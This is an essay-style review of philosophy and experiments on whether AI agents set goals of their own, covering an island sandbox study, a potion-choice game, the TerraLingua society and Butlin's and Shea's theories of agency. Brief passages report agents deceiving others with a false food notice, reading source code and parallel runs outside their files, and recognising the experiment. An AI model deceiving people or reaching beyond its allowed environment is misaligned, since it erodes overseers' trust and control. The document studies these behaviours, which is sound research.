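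Nicholas Shea (2026), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that agents need mechanisms to keep their goals from undermining each other. Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants their friends' respect. They can keep both goals, but they have to weigh them in a fairly stable way. If they sacrifice respect for food at one moment and food for respect soon afterwards, they may end up with little of either.

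According to Shea, theories that identify goals from patterns of behaviour already require some consistency, because an observer can't find a goal in behaviour that constantly undermines itself. Theories that identify goals with real internal representations don't require it, because a system could represent two goals and correctly calculate how to reach each without anything that keeps the two from interfering. Shea therefore treats coherence as a dimension of agency separate from the sophistication of the mechanisms for pursuing goals.

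More sophisticated planning can help an agent act coherently, since a planner may notice that one action will spoil another. But Shea argues that it also makes coherence harder to achieve, because a system with more goals and more ways to pursue them has more opportunities to work against itself. People are often inconsistent for this reason. Engineers who want coherent agents will have to design or train them to be coherent.

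Shea's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often coherence emerges. Selection could plausibly favour coherence, since an animal that dithers between food and water may get neither and die. An artificial world would exert this pressure only if its creatures had several needs that they couldn't meet at once. Training puts little of this pressure on a base model, because predicting inconsistent people well means predicting their inconsistency.

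### Which ingredients have emerged?

Experiments have produced several ingredients of general agency that nobody specified, but mostly in separate systems, and always with a score for something else.

| Ingredient | Artificial system in which it emerged | What training scored |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Pole-swinging agent that rarely saw the pole | Success at the task |
| Planning | Sokoban network | Success at the puzzle |
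| Taking on new goals | Base models, in part: a prompt can give them a task, but they often fail to recover from setbacks | Next-word prediction |
| Consistent ranking of outcomes | Large language models, though the ranking may not motivate them | Next-word prediction, then instructions and rewards |
| Stable trade-offs between goals | No clear case | – |

Animals have all of these to some degree, and people to a high degree, so a process without an explicit objective function can produce them together. Natural selection did this in a world where creatures had many needs and often only one chance to meet them.

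## What do trained AI agents do when they are given no task?

The Sokoban network and the pole-swinging agent each had a task. Researchers can see whether a system sets its own goals by putting it somewhere unfamiliar without a task and recording what it does. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), language-model agents received only the instruction to "do what you want". Each model had its own tendencies, which were stable from run to run.

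### Thirty hours on an island

The most detailed experiment of this kind comes from MIT. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Eko from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.7. They gave it a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the highest of which is called the Spire. Eko received the name and position of every object as text, and could move, jump, stop, pick things up, place them and throw them. The island had no score and no way to win.

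Thirteen separate agents ran for thirty hours each. Each run began with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, the software told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the software cleared the agent's conversation and restored the island, but left the agent's files alone. Eko kept one file for past events and another for knowledge and techniques, so it could pick up where it left off by reading them.

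The agents built towers, climbed, and arranged cubes into letters and constellations. One used a ring as a basketball hoop and bowled a rock at ten cubes. Some also rested, replying with a single full stop to each message that told them to continue.

The runs all started from the same state but diverged. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four built a tower of at least ten blocks. Agent 12 never got onto a platform, because its notes contained the false claim that jumping was useless for climbing. Instead, it drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its list of earlier figures each time to choose a new shape.

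To classify the agents' behaviour, the researchers watched replays and listed recurring activities. Claude Opus 4.7 then divided the transcripts into stretches of at least five minutes and labelled each one from the list. A language model also searched the 13 runs for play, which it identified by invented rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agent readily changed or dropped. It found 495 episodes, counting only visible actions on the island and not an agent's descriptions of itself as playful. The total depends on how the model separated one episode from the next.

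Some of these episodes are good evidence of goals. In its first hour, agent 1 set out to climb the Spire, but its jump fell 3.3 metres short. Over the next few hours it tried standing on a block it was carrying, then a stack of two blocks, and finally a ladder made of the rock and blocks, which worked. This behaviour shows both plasticity and persistence in Nagel's sense, and "get to the top of the Spire" predicts the attempts far better than any rule about movements. Nobody gave the agent this goal, though a tall object named "Spire" may have suggested it.

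Agent 10 taught itself to juggle two blocks. Its program counted 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, but a block takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the discrepancy and worked out that it had usually grabbed the blocks again before they left its reach. It cancelled the record, lengthened the pauses and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. An agent pursuing only a high count would have had no reason to cancel the record.

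### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave the 13 experienced agents four tasks, each with a one-hour limit, and compared them with 13 new agents whose memory files contained only instructions.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
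| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

Both groups used the same model with the same parameters, so the difference between them must have come from their memory files. The researchers confirmed this by editing the files. The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores didn't change. Agent 7's files contained a false belief that blocks stack better when thrown than when placed, and erasing it made the agent's towers taller. The researchers edited the files of only three agents, which they had selected.

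Six agents also discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher because it inherits part of the thrower's speed. The designers didn't know about this rule, which an AI coding assistant had added when it wrote the island's code. Agent 1 noticed that one such throw had risen about six units higher than it had predicted. It reasoned that a throw made while falling should go lower than one made standing still. When it tested this, the block reached 16.3 units instead of 19.6.

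As Cloos and colleagues argue, the agents did more than repeat memorised examples, because no training text described this island. That argument applies to the techniques the agents learned, but it doesn't show where they got the idea of bowling or the inclination to run experiments.

### Changing the prompt and the model

The agents in the main runs had some encouragement, because a file named SOUL.md described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The researchers ran five more agents without this file and with shorter standing instructions. The original instructions had introduced the agent as a being living in its world. The shorter version gave little more than the location of its files and of the guide to the island. The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

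Five runs could easily miss a moderate difference. The memory files also still came with their original instructions for the agent to record techniques and note what would confirm or refute each untested hypothesis. An assistant that follows instructions well might run experiments because of those instructions alone.

Other models did much less on the same island, even with SOUL.md. The researchers ran five agents with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The search for play found about 38 episodes per run for Claude, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5. So describing a curious character was not enough to produce the full range of activities, and Claude apparently didn't need such a description. The models may not be the only cause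 of these differences, because each ran inside its own company's programming assistant.

Thirteen ten-hour runs used two weaker Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. A judging model that wasn't told which model produced each run scored Opus about five times as high as Haiku on each measure of play, with Sonnet in between. Three of the Opus agents discovered the mid-jump throw within ten hours, but none of the weaker agents did. Opus may have more initiative, or it may be better at carrying out its ideas, since an agent that can't climb is unlikely to invent climbing games.

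The software also helped keep the agents active. Without the hourly resets, they slowed down after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing. In early runs, before the researchers sealed off the agents' files, some agents read the island's source code or interacted with parallel runs. Some inferred that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. Sealing the files removed those clues, but a model may still recognise an artificial world and behave as the situation seems to call for.

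### Choosing which potion to brew

An agent on the island could do almost anything, which makes its behavior hard to compare with a person's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game with only six possible goals. In each round the player chooses one of six potions, picks two or four ingredients in order, and sees whether the flask fills. The recipes never change, but the player has to discover them. After some practice and 144 free choices, the player takes a surprise test on all the potions. The 175 people in the study received nothing extra for learning recipes.

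Five models played a text version 50 times each. One of them, Centaur, was trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people. The researchers measured how varied each player's choices were using *entropy*, which is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and ln 6 (about 1.79) for one who picks all six equally often.

| Player | Variety of choices | Same potion as last time | Success in free rounds | Success in surprise test |
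|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it repeatedly. This fills the flask almost every time, but a player who knows only one of the six recipes can count on just 17% in the test. People gave up easy successes to learn the other recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the first potion on the list, even though it usually failed to brew it.

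Molinaro and colleagues tried several ways to make the models more like people. Letting GPT-5 reason in writing raised its success in the free rounds to 99% but reduced the variety of its choices to 0.04. Asking models to act as student volunteers had little effect, and neither did replacing the potions with nonsense words. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played on the same kind of web page people had used and still repeated its last choice 84% of the time.

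The researchers also tested a fishing game in which players fill nets with one kind of animal and lose their progress on a net if they switch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each, although switching was often the better choice. Persistence suggests a goal only if it serves some outcome, and here it hindered filling nets.

These results seem to conflict with the island study, where Claude agents kept finding new things to do, but both the models and the situations differed. A full flask looks like success at a task, and developers train models to succeed at tasks, so GPT-5 may have treated an open choice as a scored test. Nothing on the island signaled success in this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe, which shows that trained models don't always stop at their first success.

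### A society with no set goal

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world where agents must also survive. Twenty agents, all controlled by a version of DeepSeek-R1, start on a grid of 50 × 50 squares. Each starts with 50 units of energy and loses one at every step. An agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. Agents can eat, give energy to others or steal it from them, reproduce, and leave texts for others to read and edit.

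The default prompt told the agents that they had "no set goal" and could choose their own, then suggested exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing or fighting. The researchers compared it with two others: one that ended after the rules of the world, and one that described the agents as driven to create and innovate. They ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

| End of the prompt | Average time the population lasted | Texts per agent |
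|---|---|---|
| No set goal, with suggestions | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| Nothing after the rules | 1,590 steps | 2.3 |
| A desire to create and innovate | 108 steps | 9.6 |

An agent that never eats dies after 50 steps, so a population that lasts 1,590 steps must have fed itself and reproduced for at least fifteen lifetimes. The agents did this without any instruction to survive, but the rules described each agent as an autonomous living being, included an explanation of how to avoid starving, and came with a list of personality traits that included how strongly it was inclined to reproduce. When given a one-paragraph prompt about creativity, the agents neglected food in favour of writing and their populations soon died out, so the prompt was enough to override any goal of their own to survive.

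The agents usually cooperated, which *TerraLingua* links to the training of language models on human feedback. They could also be devious. One posted a notice that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped to keep others away and have a clear path. This is instrumental behaviour, meaning that the agent acted for what the act would make possible later.

TerraLingua resembles the artificial worlds that select only by survival, but selection contributed far less to its agents' abilities. The agents could plan, bargain and deceive from the first step, and reproduction changed their personality traits but not the model's parameters.

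### Where the goals came from

All three studies remove the task only when the models are used, not when they are trained. Nearly all of these models had already learned from an enormous amount of text by people, who pursue goals and write about games, monuments and manifestos. Most had then been trained further on instructions and rewards, which favours models that find something useful to do and keep at it. When the software instructs such a model not to stop, inventing a project may just be a way of following that instruction. Cloos and colleagues don't claim to explain how the behaviour arose.

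The island study is still good evidence that a trained model can choose specific goals that nobody gave it and pursue them by varied means for hours. But it is poor evidence about whether goals can arise without an objective function, because training on an objective had shaped every parameter of the model before the study began.

An experiment on a base model could at least separate the effects of training on prediction from those of later training. Researchers would need the same model at three stages: after training on prediction alone, after training on instructions, and after training on rewards. Ideally, the base model's training text would contain no records of AI agents at work, since it could imitate them. All three versions would use the same harness on the same island, with no description of a character and no request to continue. A base model needs some text to extend, so each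 version would continue a plain log of observations and commands. The log would open with randomly chosen commands so that it doesn't suggest someone with a purpose.

The researchers would first have to test whether each version can control the body, by starting some logs with a statement that the climber is trying to reach the Spire. A version that fails even then may be aimless in the other runs only because it lacks that control. For the versions that succeed, the researchers would infer a goal from the first few hours, then remove the rock or block the usual route and see whether the agent found another way to the same outcome.

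If the base model settled on goals and pursued them regardless of what the opening log contained, training on prediction alone would be enough to produce an agent that sets its own goals, though a loss would still have shaped that agent. If a climber's log led to climbing and a random log led to more random commands, the goals would belong to the characters in the text, as in the simulator view. If the base model could climb when the log prompted it but only the later versions climbed unprompted, comparing the versions would show whether that tendency came from instructions or from rewards.

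## Would the purposes of a trained system be its own?

Nobody asked the agents on the island to climb the Spire, but developers chose the loss and the rewards that shaped the agents' parameters, so the climbing may only be a distant result of what the developers wanted. The agents didn't choose their training, but people don't choose to get hungry either, and their hunger is still their own. It helps to ask first whether training can give a system purposes at all, and then whose they are.

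### Does training confer functions?

On the selected-effects theory, a heart's function is to pump because selection favoured earlier hearts that pumped. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language models by treating training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a particular set of parameters is what it contributes to lowering the loss.

Gradient descent isn't selection in the ordinary sense, because it adjusts a single network with no competitors. It also changes each parameter by calculating how a slightly different value would affect the loss, whereas a trait spreads under selection because of what earlier copies of it did.

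Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, avoids this problem by adopting Shea's proposal that natural selection and learning from feedback are two separate sources of functions. In both, a system or population responds to its surroundings, and feedback from the effects of its responses determines which features last. Both can also build complex adaptations step by step. On this view, a pattern of connections in an image classifier can have the function of detecting pandas.

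It is harder to say what the functions in a language model concern. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether anything inside such a model could be about the world, as opposed to other words. Drawing on theories of representation, they require that an internal state carry information about something and that it have acquired the function of doing so through learning or selection. Certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so firing when there is no edge is an error. Smoke carries information about fire, but that isn't its function, so smoke without fire isn't an error.

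Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text can pass information about the world to a language model in a similar way. The requirement that a model have a function directed at the world is harder to meet, because predicting the next word concerns only text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also considers it difficult to find such a function in training on prediction alone.

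Coelho Mollo and Millière's main candidate is later training on human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question, partly for truthfulness, and engineers use the rankings to train the model. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" "Sydney" may be a likely continuation in carelessly written text, but raters will rank it lower because it is false. The model therefore acquires the function of stating facts, and it fails to perform that function when it answers "Sydney".

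More tentatively, they suggest that prediction may be enough in limited domains. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. Tracking the board is plausibly the most efficient way to predict legal moves, so the network may have acquired that function too.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training involves selection but objects that it selects for adequate language. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so its fly detector has to work in the same world it represents. A language model instead depends on raters who have dealt with the world themselves, and in Cojocariu's view the model only borrows their connection to the world.

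Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon use the word "outside" differently, because going outside can kill them. The model keeps recommending going outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on the settlers' writing.

This example is less damaging than it seems. A frog moved to a laboratory might snap at pellets flicked past it, and evolution wouldn't correct its detector within its lifetime. The usual view is that the frog has mistaken a pellet for a fly, and the model's advice looks like a similar mistake about Mars. Cojocariu could reply that the advice is a mistake only for the people who read it.

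The point about raters is stronger. If most raters believe a popular myth, training rewards the model for repeating it, so the function of its statements may be to win approval rather than to be true. But developers also reward models for writing programs that pass automatic tests, and those results come from running the program rather than from anyone's opinion.

Even a function directed at the world is not a goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a factual statement should fit the world, while a goal is satisfied when something changes the world to fit it. They do not claim that the models they discuss are agents.

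### When is an output an action?

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that an action is behaviour controlled by thought. As Butlin explains the theory, to act, a system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings. It must also learn to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, partly because of this correlation. Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a particular state when it sees a red pellet, and learning connects this state to pecking. According to Dretske, the bird now pecks because it thinks there is a red pellet in front of it.

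A thermostat has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but it isn't an agent on this theory because it never learned to do so. Dennett asked why learning should matter, when evolution or a designer could produce the same arrangement. Butlin says the learning requirement needs more justification, but accepts it for the sake of argument.

Butlin objects that Dretske's theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although it doesn't pursue anything.

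Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*. It must use information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and the learning's function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level, meets this condition. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each move, it changes its estimate by a fraction of the error

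*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *γ* is the discount, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the next situation.

Suppose a player can take a coin worth 2 points, which ends the round, or pick up a key worth nothing and then open a door worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and each correction removes half the error. The first time the player opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate for the key rises to 2.25. This estimate is already higher than the coin's 2 points, and with practice it approaches 9. The player learns to pick up the key because the key lets it open the door later.

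Butlin applies the two requirements to several kinds of system:

| System | Does it learn which outputs to produce? | Is the learning sensitive to what outputs make possible later? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network trained to copy a game-player's moves | Yes | No | No |
| Base language model | Yes | No | No |
| Planner using a model of the world that a programmer supplied | No | It doesn't learn | No |
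| Program that learns which slot machine pays best | Yes | No, because its choices don't change the situation | No |

DQN's agency is minimal and far from general. Engineers trained it separately on each game, and it lost its ability to play one game when they trained it on another. It would probably also fail Dickinson's first test for rats, because if the door became worthless, it would keep fetching keys until further training lowered its estimates. That test separates goal-directed behaviour from habit, which Butlin's account of goals isn't meant to do. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can do something more, which may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

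A base model fails the test because its predictions don't affect what it reads next during training. People often use such a model to write long texts, where each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it can't have learned to take advantage of this. Wu and colleagues found that training shapes some of a model's internal calculations to help with later predictions, but Butlin's condition concerns outputs. Looking ahead at possible later words wouldn't satisfy the condition either if the model did so only to predict the next word better.

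Butlin still regards prediction as a crucial step towards one kind of agency. A chatbot that could predict how a person would respond to each possible remark would need only a way to evaluate the resulting conversations and a way to use those evaluations to choose what to say.

Training on human feedback is harder to classify. If each word counts as a separate output, early outputs affect what the model can write later, and a good rating for the finished answer reinforces them. If the whole answer is a single output and the exchange ends there, the model is more like the program choosing between slot machines. This doubt doesn't arise for models that developers reward for long tasks, such as repairing software through a series of commands, so many current AI agents would probably qualify.

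Butlin's theory also bears on whether agency could emerge without a score. It requires learning that works to increase a particular kind of feedback, which is very close to requiring a reward, though no one needs to have chosen it. The creatures on the beach inherited fixed networks and didn't learn during their lives, so under this theory they couldn't be agents, however well they foraged. Selection without a score could produce agents only by first producing creatures that learn from feedback. Someone who agrees with Dennett that evolution can substitute for learning has no reason to accept this restriction.

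### Two players with the same moves

The copy in the table is a second network trained to make the same moves as DQN, using a record of what DQN would do in every situation in a game. Nobody watching the two networks play could tell them apart, but Butlin counts only DQN as an agent.

The original and the copy act for different reasons. The original picks up the key because doing so led to points, while the copy picks it up because the original did. Points explain the copy's behaviour only indirectly, by explaining what was in the records. If the original had a useless habit of spinning round at every doorway, the copy would learn to spin too, even if it lost points.

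This difference would show if training continued. If the designers made the coin worth 20 points, the original would learn to take it, while the copy would still pick up the key until somebody gave it new records. But Butlin holds that a system is still an agent after engineers stop training it, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. The test is therefore to compare the two networks once neither can learn.

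The two systems could then, in principle, have identical parameters, yet only one would be an agent. An engineer who mixed up the two files could never find out which was which. This is the Swampman problem in a form that could arise with ordinary software. Butlin accepts this consequence and agrees that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

Butlin argues against relying on present causes because neither AlexNet nor DQN reasons much before producing an output, so it would be hard to distinguish them with a theory based on reasoning in the moment. But a theory could use other facts about the present. From many different positions, DQN's moves change the game in ways that lead to points, while AlexNet's labels don't affect which pictures it sees next.

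A theory that bases purposes on history might also allow the second network to have them. On Millikan's account, roughly, a thing can get its function from earlier things it copies. The second network copies tendencies that lasted in the first because they raised the score, so its moves might inherit the function of raising the score, even though its own training ignored the score. Similarly, when an apprentice copies a baker's method without understanding it, the kneading still has a purpose, though that purpose may be the baker's rather than the apprentice's.

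Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. On Butlin's theory, a small model trained only by imitation would not be an agent, even if it repaired the same programs as the larger one by the same steps. As long as neither model was still learning, anyone relying on them, or trying to stop them from doing damage, would have no reason to treat them differently. If both found new ways to reach an outcome when someone blocked the usual way, we would have equally good evidence that each had goals. Butlin's theory therefore works better as an explanation of how systems come to have goals than as a condition for having them.

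### Purposes imposed from outside

Even if current AI agents have goals, those goals might not be their own. *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, 2026) introduces a paper in *Mind & Language* that argues for this view. Shea accepts that AI agents and living things both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but holds that living things have purposes of their own, while current AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside.

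According to Shea, this is true even when an AI system pursues a goal its makers didn't want. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin and ran to the wall may be an example. Nobody wanted this behavior, but the agent learned it from a reward that people had set for their own reasons. Similarly, a courier who goes to the wrong place after misreading an address is still on someone else's errand.

A purpose also doesn't have to be chosen to be an agent's own, since foxes don't choose to be hungry. Shea says that purposes in nature arise in synergy with goal-directed behaviour, and that this synergy is absent from current AI systems.

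One way to develop this idea, though perhaps not Shea's own, is to look at what goal-seeking does for the system itself. A fox that catches rabbits survives and raises cubs that can catch rabbits too, while a fox that fails goes hungry. Past successes explain why foxes hunt at all. But when a language model repairs a program, its parameters stay on a disk whether or not the repair works, and its mistakes have consequences for it only if people decide that they should.

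Companies keep and copy models that work well and retire others, somewhat as farmers bred the sheepdogs that herded best. A sheepdog seems to have purposes of its own even though it was bred for herding. But dogs also have hunger and fear, which their ancestors had long before any farmer bred them. A language model has nothing comparable, except what it has learned to imitate from human writing.

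By this standard, the creatures on the beach have come closer to purposes of their own than language models have. Nobody scored their trips inland for biomass, which help them produce offspring that make the same trips. But the creatures can do very little else. *TerraLingua*'s agents also have to eat to survive, but their abilities came from earlier training. The island agents could keep a technique in their notes because it had worked in a project they had chosen. This is a small step towards behaviour that lasts because it serves the agent's own goals, although people supplied the notebook and told the agents to use it.

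Shea thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own, and already sees "tiny hints" of this. But developers could choose to build increasingly powerful tools instead, in which case purposes would still come only from living things.

### Does the past matter once the system exists?

The best reply to these historical theories is that a system's past can affect what it does next only through its present state. Two agents with the same parameters, memory files and surroundings will tend to behave alike, whatever produced them. Someone who fully understood how an agent works now could predict its behaviour without knowing its history.

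Several definitions of agency leave out history for this or similar reasons. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues interpret agency as acting as if trying to steer the world in a particular direction.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by an internal capacity, the ability to model what would happen if it took different actions, and applies this definition to both natural and artificial systems. DQN would probably not qualify, because it estimates how good each move is without predicting what will happen next. A copy of a planning program might qualify if it had learned to model outcomes as well as to repeat the program's moves. Butlin reaches the opposite verdicts on DQN and copies.

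*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene in a system to check whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal. Researchers could run these tests without knowing where the system came from. Bush and colleagues ran broadly similar experiments on the Sokoban network, in which changing the network's internal plan changed its route.

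Defenders of the historical theory can answer that having a goal involves standards of success and failure, which prediction alone doesn't supply. For example, no movement of a glacier counts as a mistake, even if we can predict how it will move. Butlin sees the theory's ability to explain where such standards come from as a potential advantage.

But a system's current goal can set the standard for whether it succeeds or fails. When agent 1's jump fell short of the Spire, the attempt failed, regardless of whether training, natural selection or a lightning strike had produced the agent.

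The reply therefore counts against theories that make history a condition for having goals. It doesn't refute Shea, who accepts that AI agents have purposes and asks where those purposes come from. The answer may not help us predict an agent's next attempt on the Spire, but Shea thinks it matters for ethics and the welfare of AI systems.

Failing at a goal can probably harm a system even when the goal does not help keep that system going. For example, someone whose parents raised them to run the family business may be miserable when it fails, even if they never needed the money and would not have chosen the business for themselves. This weakens one reason for thinking that a system's welfare depends on whether its purposes are its own.
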